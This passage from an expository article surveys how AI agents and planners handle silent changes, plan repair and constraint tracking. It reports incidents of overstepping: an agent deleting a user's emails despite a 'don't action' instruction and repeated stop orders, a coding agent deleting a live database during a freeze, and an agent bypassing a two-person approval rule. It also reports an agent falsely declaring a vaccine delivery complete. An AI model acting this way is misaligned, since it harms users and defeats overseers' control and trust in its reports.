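| General monitor | 0.89 | 83% | 0.81 |

The last column counts each call as one lost day of work, a tenth of the period, so it subtracts a tenth of the share of periods with a call. The general monitor scores 0.89 − 0.083, or about 0.81. It scores higher than the program's checks until a call takes up 3.7 days of work. A call here took about 42 minutes, so the frequent alarms were worth having. They would be harder to justify if each one stopped a robot in a hospital corridor and a porter had to come.

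In periods where the change made the program fail, replacing the program's checks with the general monitor raised performance by 0.35 in Seaquest and 0.28 in the online service. Keeping the checks but assuming perfect repairs raised it by only 0.01 and 0.03, respectively.

### How common silent changes are

ToolMaze and the study by Cao and colleagues both introduced faults deliberately, so neither measured how often plans encounter silent changes in ordinary use. Each change in Cao and colleagues' tests was permanent, and ToolMaze's transient faults disappeared after one call, so neither pattern matches a crowd that blocks a corridor for 20 minutes. ToolMaze also left out faults that cause further faults in other tools. Cao and colleagues judged failure only by the task score, so they would have counted a program as working if it kept its score while breaking a safety limit.

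Silent failures occur in real software. Dip and colleagues sent deliberately mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them accepted at least one without reporting an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter, which in the worst case made the count 691 times too high. If the provider of one of these APIs renamed a filter after an agent had made its plan, the agent could get a wrong count without warning. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, found 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information or functions were missing.

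These studies searched for faults, so they show that silent failures exist but not how often an agent would meet one. Panthi and Abdelfattah came closer to measuring that by running their detector on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. It flagged 0.80% of them. Some flagged responses were real silent failures, such as error messages inside responses marked as successful, but the researchers didn't confirm every case. Some flags may be false alarms, since the detector also flagged 1.39% of results in simulated runs without faults. It would also have missed many errors hidden in plausible text.

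## Whether a system that sees the change gives up its plan

A system can receive correct information about a change and still carry on as before. In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater on the way to its landing site, the ground below it dropped by about 3 km and its altitude reading jumped. The space writer Mehta notes in *Moon Monday #129* that the reading was correct. But it differed so much from the software's own estimate that the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on.

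According to ispace (2023), the lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, and its software calculated that it had reached the surface when it was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell to the ground.

The filter was a sensible precaution because sensors do fail. Whether a sudden 3 km jump means a fault or a cliff depends on the terrain. Suppose a sensor fault causes such a jump in 1 descent out of 100, and flat ground causes one in 1 out of 10,000. On a flat route, a jump is then 99% likely to be a fault. On a route over a crater rim, every descent produces a jump, so the same reading is almost no evidence of a fault. ispace changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations didn't adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

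The lander later had another sign that its estimate was wrong when it didn't touch down as predicted. A filter that permanently rejects a sensor can't use such a sign. Restoring the sensor at that point might have corrected the estimate, although the lander may not have had enough fuel left to land from 5 km.

### Changes that defeat a plan midway

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents recover when their plan stops working. The benchmark has 227 tasks in simulated software for jobs such as booking travel and delivering medical supplies. Partway through each task, a hidden trigger changes the data or the available tools. The researchers kept a task only if the trigger made the original plan fail, for example because a tool returned an error or an expected result didn't appear. The agent could therefore usually find some sign of the change, unlike with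 many silent changes.

The table shows the nine types of change. A dash marks the types that Hui and colleagues didn't single out as easy or hard.

| Type of change | Example | How agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Time window expires | A hotel booking times out during planning | Relatively well |
| Priorities change order | An airline moves a flight earlier, so the transfers no longer fit | Badly |
| Quota resets | Promotional tickets expire at midnight | – |
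| Wrong site | A reserved vehicle moves to another depot | Relatively well |
| Dependency blocked | A warehouse lockdown stops all dispatches | – |
| Route restricted | New customs rules close a border crossing | Badly |
| Resources shift | Peak demand draws cars away from residential areas | Relatively well |
| Failure spreads | An outage at a hub disrupts regional stock | Badly |
| Handoff fails | A medical sample misses its window because of clock drift | Badly |

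For most tasks, software checked the final state against a list of requirements. In 30 tasks, the change made success impossible, and the agent had to recognise this and tell the user.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.78% | 31.34% | 23.73% | 52.22% | 35.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.91% | 29.85% | 24.29% | 52.22% | 34.51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.56% | 30.35% | 21.47% | 52.22% | 33.19% |
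| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.62% | 27.86% | 15.82% | 63.33% | 32.16% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 35.39%, but it didn't necessarily stick to its old plan in the other two-thirds of tasks. When the researchers removed the triggers, all four models they compared did better, so the changes account for part of the difficulty. The tasks also require long sequences of correct tool calls, which agents can get wrong even when nothing changes.

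The scores date from May 2026, and models have improved since. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this newer model, playing unfamiliar games whose rules it had to work out, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It also developed its own shorthand for keeping track of the game. A model that tracks its surroundings this well would probably score above 35% on STT-Arena, but the games don't test what it does when a change makes its plan unworkable.

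### Three ways to go wrong after a change

Hui and colleagues compared successful runs with failed ones and found three recurring mistakes, though they don't give a frequency for any of them.

The dominant mistake, they say, is acting on an outdated picture of the world. In their example, an agent had to make sure that irrigation of a field began at 7:00. It looked for an existing schedule under a name it had guessed, and the software reported that no such schedule existed. The agent tried more than 20 other names, but never checked whether the field had a schedule or considered creating one. FF-Replan would also keep trying to use a broken lift, but this agent varied its request slightly each time, so a rule against repeating the same call wouldn't have stopped it. The example fits the label loosely, because the agent was holding on to its own assumption and nothing shows that a schedule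 had ever existed.

An agent can also notice a failure and misread the cause. One agent had to book a flight from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam. While it was booking, a new rule began requiring some passengers to have a transit visa, and the airline's system rejected the booking because the passenger was ineligible for the route. The agent treated this as a formatting error and retried with different versions of the passenger's number. It then confirmed that the flight still had seats, concluded that the problem had been temporary, and tried again. Finally, it switched to a connection through Frankfurt, where the same visa rule applied.

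The remaining mistake comes after the agent has given up its old plan, when it treats one successful action as proof that it has met the goal. An agent had to send 500 doses of vaccine to a clinic before 15:00. The refrigeration failed at the first warehouse, so the agent turned to a second one, which had 320 doses. It reserved them, sent a van and reported that the task was complete, although the shipment was 180 doses short. A third warehouse had 200 doses, but the agent never checked there.

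### What helped

Reasoning before acting substantially improved the scores of the Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models that Hui and colleagues tested, but made almost no difference for Qwen. The researchers suggest that Qwen wrote detailed summaries in its non-reasoning mode, which may have given it some of the same benefit.

Repeated attempts helped less than one might expect. The researchers gave three models eight attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Even the best model solved fewer than half the tasks, so it failed the rest on all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, eight attempts would solve about 97% of tasks (1 − 0.65⁸ ≈ 0.97). Making eight attempts is also less practical when each one sends out a real van.

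Agents with no user to consult did worse and often got stuck in loops. The simulated user sometimes had useful information. In one task, a clinic has shortened its opening hours, and the user will mention a second receiving bay that stays open later, but only if the agent asks.

Hui and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,212 example runs that another model had first cleaned up. The cleaning model could delete, reorder or edit existing steps, and it favoured runs in which the agent diagnosed a failure instead of retrying blindly, refreshed its information and checked the final result. The table combines the easy, medium and hard tasks in one column, weighted by the number of tasks at each level.

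| Version of the small model | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
| Trained on original examples | 19.5% | 47.0% | 23.1% | 32.7 |
| Trained on cleaned examples | 19.6% | 61.1% | 25.1% | 15.3 |
| Cleaned examples, then reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.2% | – |

Cleaning the examples more than halved the number of tool calls, but nearly all the improvement in the score came from impossible tasks. The model learned to recognise these tasks and stop, which is valuable, but it got no better at finding a new plan when one existed. Eight of the models in the comparison, including all five closed ones, scored higher than the final version, although the paper's abstract says it outperforms frontier models.

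### Pilots who press on

People make a similar mistake, which aviation researchers call *plan continuation error*. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Mechanisms of Pilots' Plan Continuation Errors*, define it as failing to revise a flight plan when new evidence indicates the plan is no longer safe. It usually involves weather, and in the typical case a pilot navigating by sight continues into cloud.

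The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that 76% of accidents of this kind were fatal, and that pilots were most likely to fly into cloud in the last fifth of the planned distance. They may continue because of the time and effort they have already spent, a tendency called *sunk cost*, or because they have less flying left and the destination may be the nearest place to land. The accident figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

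*Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* tested whether pilots who have flown further are more likely to continue into worsening weather. In this 2024 experiment, 36 licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights, one along a coast as the weather worsened and one over mountains as cloud spread beneath the aircraft. Pilots broke the rules for flying by sight on 42% of the flights. Those who had flown further were more likely to continue along the coast, but the experiment's summary reports no such effect over the mountains. The pilots who continued also judged the risks differently and tolerated more risk.

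*The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions* (Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, 2002), an earlier simulator study, found nearly the opposite. Pilots who met bad weather early flew into it for longer before turning back than those who met it late. If sunk cost were the main cause, the late group should have flown on for longer. The result makes more sense if pilots misjudged the weather.

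Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, found signs of misjudgement in 32 pilots from a university training programme. About 45 minutes into a simulated flight, visibility fell from five miles to two, and the pilots had five minutes to decide whether to turn back. The best predictors of their choice were how accurately they estimated the visibility, how highly they rated their own skill and judgement, and how often they took risks. A pilot can misread the weather, or read it correctly but underestimate the danger. A pilot can also know the danger and continue in order to get home, which is the only one of these three cases that resembles sunk cost.

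### Where the comparison with pilots fails

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found little sunk-cost effect in the language model gpt-oss-120B, though models that learn from human writing might be expected to show one. It compared the model's decisions in written scenarios with and without a sentence about an earlier investment. Adding the sentence changed the share of decisions to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points in any of 12 conditions, compared with about 35 points in people. But the scenarios stated outright that continuing had poor prospects, which an agent in the middle of a task has to work out for itself.

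Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, came closer to that situation. Their agents had to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents about fictional people and events. Each agent began with a record of ten earlier steps written by the researchers. In one version, the steps followed a trail that led nowhere, while in the other, which was about as long, they covered irrelevant documents. The researchers then recorded whether the agent found the productive trail.

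Eight of nine models switched less often after the dead-end record than after the irrelevant one. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of trials after the irrelevant record and in 23.5% after the dead end. For the other seven of these models, the drop ranged from 3.6 to 17.4 points, including 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the effect may come from the instruction to continue from where they had left off, which an agent could reasonably read as a request to stay on the same trail.

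In a separate test, Xiao and Yu described the same dead-end work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching for any model. The agents' behaviour depended on what the record contained, not on who had done the work. This is unlike human sunk cost, if one explanation of it is right, that people feel responsible for a course of action they chose.

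Flight crews and language models are likely to need different remedies. An airline can ask a dispatcher on the ground, who has nothing invested in the flight, for a second opinion, but a second language model that reads the same record as the first may also be swayed by it to continue the plan.

Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, match 12 common causes of human error with counterparts in AI agents. For example, they match fatigue with having more context than the agent can process, and complacency with relying on training data over new information. The list is a useful guide to what might go wrong, but it rests on analogy, and Bellay and colleagues ran no experiments. Similar errors can also need different remedies, since rest helps a tired pilot but not an agent with an overlong transcript.

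### Changing what the agent reads

If an agent's message history keeps it on its old plan, replacing that history should help. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, tested this with GPT-5 on altered STT-Arena tasks, in which the user changed a requirement partway through. The pass rate was 11% for agents that kept the full history and 52% for agents that kept their completed work but had the history replaced by a summary of what was done and what remained.

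The old transcript can't be the only problem, though, because agents that restarted the task also passed just 11%. The summary gave the agent a correct account of the remaining work, which may have been the hardest part to produce. A system that had to write its own summary could make the same mistakes in it.

Chowdhury also studied how an agent should decide which earlier results to keep. Suppose the agent is looking for a hotel and has filtered a list by location, then by rating. The user now asks for somewhere near the airport. The rating requirement hasn't changed, so a model that considers the rating step alone may keep its result. But that step filtered a list of hotels in the wrong area, so the result is useless. If the user had only asked to see reviews as well, both results would still be valid.

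No rule that examines each step in isolation can handle every such case, because a step looks the same whether or not an earlier one has become invalid. Chowdhury instead proposes asking the model only what has changed and letting ordinary software follow the dependencies between steps. The software uses the same information that causal links record in a classical plan.

On 188 artificial problems, GPT-4o achieved 28% of the possible savings from reusing earlier work when it judged each step separately, and it kept 30 results that were no longer valid. When it also knew whether the preceding steps were still valid, it achieved 52% of the savings and kept two invalid results. With the single question, GPT-4o and two other models achieved all the savings and kept no invalid results. All three models are old. The method works only if the agent has recorded what each step depends on, and it can't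 undo a step such as sending a van.

### Finding the evidence and accepting it

An agent may keep a mistaken belief because it never finds the contrary evidence, or because it reads that evidence and dismisses it. Xiao and Yu separated these failures by adding a wrong suggestion to some questions. In those questions, the user named a candidate answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows the effect of the suggestion in percentage points. It also shows how often agents that had opened a document supporting the right answer still gave a wrong answer naming the suggested candidate.

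| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding opposing evidence | Drop in opening it | Followed suggestion after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |

The two GPT-5.6 models searched in ways that didn't turn up the opposing evidence, but they rarely followed the suggestion once they had opened that evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found the evidence but often left it unopened. MiniMax M2.5 mostly opened it but still followed the suggestion almost half the time. Three Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

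Better monitoring would help an agent that misses the evidence more than one that finds it and dismisses it. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading answer, Qwen3-Next opened more of that evidence and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points but opened hardly any more of the evidence, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened 7 points more of the evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. These agents were checking a user's guess against documents that never changed, so the results apply only indirectly to a plan that a change has made unworkable.

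### When keeping a damaged plan is right

An agent that abandons its plan readily can waste a lot of effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compared ten kinds of agent on 400 simulated household tasks. Reflexion and CoPAL had similar success rates (56.3% and 55.8%), but they differed by a factor of 4.8 in recovery cost, which covers extra planning, movement and retries, as well as lost progress and added risk.

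Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, works out when an agent should keep a damaged plan and repair it. Other people may have arranged their work around the plan, so every changed action can cost them something. Repair is better than replanning when

c_R + Δ + σD_R < c_P + σD_P.

Here c_R and c_P are the amounts of computation needed to find the repair and the new plan, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the new one. D_R and D_P are the numbers of actions each option changes, and σ is the burden each change places on other people.

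Suppose the hospital robot can repair its delivery round in one minute, changing one stop, or replan it in two minutes, changing six. The repaired round takes six minutes longer than the replanned one. If each changed stop takes up σ minutes of staff time, repair takes 7 + σ minutes in total and replanning takes 2 + 6σ, so the robot should keep the repaired plan, despite its longer round, when σ is more than one. If replanning took no time and nobody else relied on the plan, the robot would have no reason to keep it. Faster planning doesn't remove the reason to keep a plan that other people rely on.

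The shape of the plan matters too. In a plan of n actions, if R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on another, directly or through other actions, a fault in a randomly chosen action makes the agent recheck

1 + R/n

actions on average. The vaccine plan's four steps form a single chain with six such pairs, so the average is 2.5. For four unrelated errands it is 1. Deeper damage makes repair harder, so an agent should give up a chain of steps sooner than a set of separate errands. If even the best new plan isn't worth its cost and repair is no better, the agent should abandon the goal or ask a person.

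Tewari also allows for each repair making the next one harder, in which case the agent should eventually rebuild the plan.

These results come from a mathematical model, which Tewari checked with numerical calculations rather than by testing agents. They don't justify the irrigation agent's guess at 20 names, which neither repaired a plan nor saved anyone trouble. The model also treats a worse plan as a loss that other savings can outweigh. That is reasonable for a delivery round that takes six minutes longer, but a hospital wouldn't accept a route through the isolation ward, however much it saved.

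## Whether a revised plan still respects the constraints

The original plan respected the ward ban and the vaccine's time limit only because the lift route happened to avoid the isolation ward and take 20 minutes. The software passed neither limit to the planner as part of the goal, so a new plan can break either one. When the lift stops, a planner given only the goal "box at clinic" chooses the 22-minute route through the ward. If it is also given the ward ban, it chooses the 40-minute ramp, which is too slow to keep the vaccine cold.

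When the robot's software requests a new route, it has to subtract any part of the original limit the robot has already used. If the limit is 35 minutes and the robot finds the lift out of order at minute 5, the software has to request a route of at most 30 minutes. If it passed on the original limit, the planner would accept a 32-minute route, which would arrive at minute 37.

Some constraints come from outside the task description. If a nurse has agreed to meet the robot at the bridge, a new route may leave the nurse waiting. A user may give a language-model agent an instruction in conversation that later drops out of the text the model reads. The agent has to check a revised plan against all of these constraints. Some agents in STT-Arena skipped this final check.

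### Repairing a plan instead of replacing it

We might expect an agent that keeps most of its old plan to respect most of the constraints too. In a 2006 paper, Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina called this continuity between plans *plan stability*. They measured the distance between two plans by adding the number of actions dropped from the old plan to the number added in the new one. If the vaccine robot replaces the lift ride with the ramp and changes nothing else, the distance is 2. Tewari reports that in one set of delivery problems, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%. Replanning starts from scratch, so it doesn't favor the original actions over others that would work as well.

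Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that reusing a plan takes no less computation in the worst case than planning from scratch. Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be even harder, because the planner has to find a plan that works and also confirm that no other working plan keeps more.

Robots may rarely meet the worst case. Yuan and Holladay (2026), in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, tested repair on a robot arm that learns about objects by handling them, for example by pushing a mug to see whether it moves. When a result differs from what the plan assumed, the software deletes the remaining actions that can no longer work and keeps the others. It then looks for a few steps that connect the current state to the next action it kept. If it can't reach that action, it tries later ones, and it replans from scratch only if it can't reach any of them.

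They compared this method in simulation with a variant that replanned from scratch after every mismatch. The table shows results for the harder version of each task. The times are averages over the trials that both methods completed.

| Task | Planning during execution, repair | Planning during execution, replanning | Completed, repair | Completed, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the movable objects | 54 s | 527 s | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
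| Sort pens by whether they write | 14 s | 99 s | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Put objects in unlocked drawers | 100 s | 235 s | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Empty containers and move them | 22 s | 237 s | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Repairing plans instead of replanning cut planning time during execution by up to 91%. Total time fell by at most 65%, because both versions also had to make a first plan and move the arm. Replanning was faster overall in one of the eight settings, the easier drawer task, where it took 146 seconds and repair took 181. About two-thirds of that difference came from making the first plan, before there was anything to repair.

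A repaired plan can still break a constraint, because the connecting steps only have to establish the preconditions of an action the robot has kept. For the vaccine robot, the next usable action after the lift ride is crossing the bridge, which requires the robot to be upstairs with the box. If the ward route also leads upstairs, the robot can cross the ward and finish its old plan with every other step unchanged, so this repair scores very well on plan stability.

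Yuan and Holladay's robot also revises its goal. If a mug won't move, the software removes it from the list of objects to put away, which is correct because the task covers only movable objects. A hospital robot would need a more careful rule, because when the ward ban keeps it from reaching the clinic in time, it can safely give up the delivery but not the ban.

### Promises made under the old plan

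Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, define replanning as solving the new problem subject to any constraints left by the old plan. They compare starting afresh with no such constraints, staying as close as possible to the old actions, and honouring *commitments*, which are facts that other agents depend on.

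The planner treats commitments as *soft goals*. It tries to achieve each one and incurs a penalty for each it misses. If they were hard goals, there might be no valid plan, because the change that broke the original plan may have made some commitments impossible to keep. To track the commitments, the software adds copies of the relevant actions, which also record that a promised fact has come true. The planner then looks for a plan that reaches the main goal with the lowest total penalty.

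The researchers tested all three versions on 48 problems in a simulated warehouse, where packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down. Starting afresh was orders of magnitude faster. Staying close to the old plan changed the fewest actions but generally broke the most commitments.

Suppose one of the ten steps in a delivery round is collecting a blood sample that the laboratory expects by noon. A repair that drops only this step breaks the promise to the laboratory, even though it keeps 90% of the plan. A round with ten different steps might still collect the sample on time. Talamadupula and colleagues add that an action the planner keeps may no longer produce the promised result, because conditions have changed.

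The experiment used one invented warehouse and one planner, and it counted a forklift holding a package as a commitment whether or not anyone was relying on it. The result is therefore good evidence that a revised plan can resemble the original and still break commitments, but it doesn't establish how often repair breaks commitments that matter. Every broken commitment also had the same penalty, so the planner would have broken one about a transfusion to keep two about laundry. A designer can fix that by varying the penalties, but the ward ban shouldn't be represented as a penalty, even a large one, because keeping enough other commitments could outweigh it.

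A planner can honour only the commitments that somebody has recorded. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, give the example of a team of coding agents that had to remove an outdated option from a program. One agent deleted a stored value that, according to the plan, no other agent would need, but a second agent's code still read it. Both agents finished successfully, and the conflict appeared only when the combined program failed its tests.

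Running the agents in parallel, in the order the plan required, took about 40% less time than running them one after another, but it produced errors of this kind. The researchers gave the failed plan back to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies and wrote a new plan. The new plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the agents one by one. This remedy suits software, where a team can run tests before releasing anything, but a hospital would not learn about an unrecorded promise until the nurse complained.

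### When to repair, replan or give up

The rule for choosing between repair and replanning in Tewari's November 2026 paper is part of a larger model, which also lets the agent abandon its goal. The three payoffs are

repair: V − Δ − c_R − σD_R

replanning: V − c_P − σD_P

abandoning: W.

V is the value of finishing with the best plan available after the change, and W is the value of the best alternative to finishing, such as returning the vaccine to the refrigerator. As before, c_R and c_P are the computation each option needs, Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is, D_R and D_P are the numbers of changed actions, and σ is the burden each change places on other people.

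Suppose finishing a delivery round is worth 30 minutes of staff time and abandoning it is worth 15. Replanning takes 2 minutes and changes six stops. If the damage is shallow, repair takes 1 minute, changes one stop and makes the round 6 minutes longer. If the damage is deep, repair takes 3 minutes, changes four stops and makes the round 12 minutes longer.

| Damage | Burden per changed stop | Repair | Replanning | Abandoning | Best choice |
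|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1.5 | 21.5 | 19 | 15 | Repair |
| Deep | 1.5 | 9 | 19 | 15 | Replan |
| Shallow | 3 | 20 | 10 | 15 | Repair |
| Deep | 3 | 3 | 10 | 15 | Abandon |

The value of repair falls as the damage gets deeper, while the values of replanning and abandoning stay the same, so the agent should switch away from repair at no more than one depth. Beyond that depth, the choice between replanning and abandoning in this example depends on σ, the burden per changed stop. If σ is high enough, repair can beat replanning at every depth.

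How many steps a fault affects depends on how the steps are linked. In a plan of n steps where each depends on the one before, a fault in a randomly chosen step puts (n + 1)/2 steps in doubt on average, counting the faulty one, or 6.5 steps in a 12-step plan. If the same 12 steps form three independent chains of four, the average is 2.5. These figures are upper estimates because they assume that nothing can replace the faulty step. If a lift is out of service but another goes to the same floor, for example, the later steps may be unaffected.

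In the model, if a manager has to approve every revision, however small, the approval time counts equally against repair and replanning. It therefore doesn't affect the choice between them, but it does make abandoning the goal more attractive.

The weakest part of the model is σ, which penalizes every changed action. Tewari uses it to represent the trouble a revision causes other people, but the warehouse experiment showed that changing only a few actions can break many commitments. Penalizing each broken commitment would serve that purpose better, although someone would have to list the commitments first. The agent would also have to rule out any plan that breaks a fixed limit before comparing payoffs.

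Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the value of investments Tewari may hold. The results are mathematical, and Tewari didn't test them on real agents or workplaces.

### Giving the planner its constraints again

Tewari cites the travel-planning benchmark in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) as consistent with the model. The benchmark gave three systems a traveller's original request, an accepted itinerary and news that a flight, hotel or attraction was no longer available. A revised itinerary counted as a success only if it still met the traveller's requirements, budget and schedule.

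The replanning system used a language model to extract the requirements from the request, then passed them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for a combination that satisfies them all. The repair system, IPyHOPPER, used no language model. It rebuilt the hierarchy of tasks behind the old itinerary and replaced the smallest part it could, moving to larger parts if that failed. The third system had a language model edit the itinerary directly.

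Five hundred cases had one disruption. In 125 of them, the traveller had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, and the correct response was to report that no itinerary would work. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all had a solution. The table shows results for the two language-model systems using Gemini 3.8 Flash. The share of the itinerary kept is calculated from successful revisions only.

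| System | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Direct editing | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

Replanning could respect the constraints because it started from the full request, but it changed about a third of the itinerary after a single disruption, whereas successful repairs made just one change. The solver wasn't told to stay close to the old itinerary, and a replanner given that instruction might keep more of it.

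The results also suggest that constraints can get lost before the solver starts. The replanning system correctly refused all 125 impossible requests when Gemini extracted the requirements, but only 85 when DeepSeek V4 Flash did. The solver was the same, so DeepSeek may have left out or misread the required hotel in some cases, allowing the solver to find an itinerary without it. Yuan and colleagues also counted malformed answers as failures, which could instead explain some of the 40.

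Repair occasionally came close to the bad cases that Nebel and Koehler's proof allows. When there were several disruptions, repair typically took 2.3 seconds, but it reached its 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases. Those 12 cases account for more than half of its failures and most of its 20-second average time.

Replanning succeeded more often than repair only when the system used Gemini, and its lead was clear only with several disruptions. Tewari notes that this fits the model, in which deep damage and a good replanner both favour starting again, but Tewari didn't estimate any of the model's quantities from the data. Yuan and colleagues warn that their systems also differed in the feedback and computing time they received, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of repairing instead of replanning. The itineraries differed between the cases with several disruptions, so these cases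 don't show how much harder each extra disruption makes the task.

### Instructions lost from an agent's memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches that limit, many agents use *compaction*, which replaces the conversation so far with a summary. If the summary omits a constraint that the user stated only in that conversation, the agent no longer has any record of it.

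In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. The main first-hand account is Yue's posts, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced. Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". A screenshot shows the agent issuing deletion commands while Yue tells it three times to stop. She eventually had to run to the computer to shut the agent down.

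Yue says the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost the instruction in the process. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If Yue is right, the testing gave false reassurance, because the test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction.

The posts are good evidence that the agent acted against its instructions, but weaker evidence of why. TechCrunch couldn't independently verify what happened to the inbox, and its article *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says only that compaction may have caused the agent to skip the instruction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted the instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. Losing the original instruction also wouldn't explain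 why the agent carried on after three new orders to stop. The agent later admitted breaking the instruction, but a language model can write such an admission from the user's complaint alone.

Experiments provide better evidence that compaction loses instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an almost identical case, in which a user asks for suggestions and tells the agent not to act yet. The summary omits that instruction and describes the task as deleting promotional emails. When the user says to continue, the agent deletes ten emails without approval.

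*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured how often this kind of loss occurs. In a programming benchmark where agents had three rules to follow, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. But for models that can read a million tokens at once, compaction barely changed benchmark scores. An agent can finish a program without remembering which files it was supposed to leave alone, so a developer who looked only at the scores could conclude that compaction was harmless.

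An agent can remember a constraint and still break it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly documented incidents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then reported that it had done so without permission. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours. It had inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to a live system.

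These incidents can't show how often agents break rules, because public records include only reported cases. They do illustrate the value of enforcing a rule outside the model. If the database had rejected deletions during the freeze, it wouldn't have mattered what Replit's agent remembered or how it reasoned. The Kiro incident shows that such a barrier works only if the agent lacks the access rights to bypass it.

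### Keeping constraints separate from the plan

*Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting the user's constraints and storing them separately, so that the summary can't omit them. The planner in *R-HTN* similarly keeps its directives, which are tests on the state of the world, separate from the list of tasks it revises.

Before each action, the program tests every directive against the current state, then against the state it predicts the action will produce. If either state breaks a directive, the program changes the task list. In the main experiment, it chose the permitted move that left the aircraft closest to its destination. It then replanned the rest of the route under the same directives.

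The experiment simulated five aircraft, each with its own destination, on a grid with ten forbidden zones. The zones moved at random, at a rate the researchers varied. Each rate was tested in 100 runs, and the table gives the range of average results across the rates.

| What the aircraft do | Destinations reached, out of five | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the directives | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
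| Stop before breaking a directive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Change the plan and continue | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The most informative comparison is between the aircraft that stopped and those that replanned. Both obeyed the directives, but those that replanned reached nearly twice as many destinations. The aircraft that ignored the directives did poorly largely because of the scoring. Each aircraft had 38 points, and each move into, within or out of a forbidden zone used 20, so two such moves ended its trip.

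The lack of violations is also less impressive than it looks, because looking one step ahead was enough to avoid them. A zone could never appear on top of an aircraft, there was always a gap between zones, and every move had its predicted result. In a real building, someone might close off the area where the robot is already standing.

Predicting one step ahead isn't enough for the vaccine's time limit, because a robot that set off up the ramp would break no directive until minute 35. *R-HTN* leaves longer predictions and reasoning about quantities such as fuel to future work.

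Directives can also conflict. If an action breaks more than one, the program picks one of them arbitrarily and revises the plan to satisfy it. That choice could send the vaccine robot through the ward to save time. If the robot treated both limits as absolute, it would have no permitted route, so under *R-HTN* it would stop. Stopping in the corridor would break neither limit, but the vaccine would still spoil unless someone had also told the robot to take the box back.
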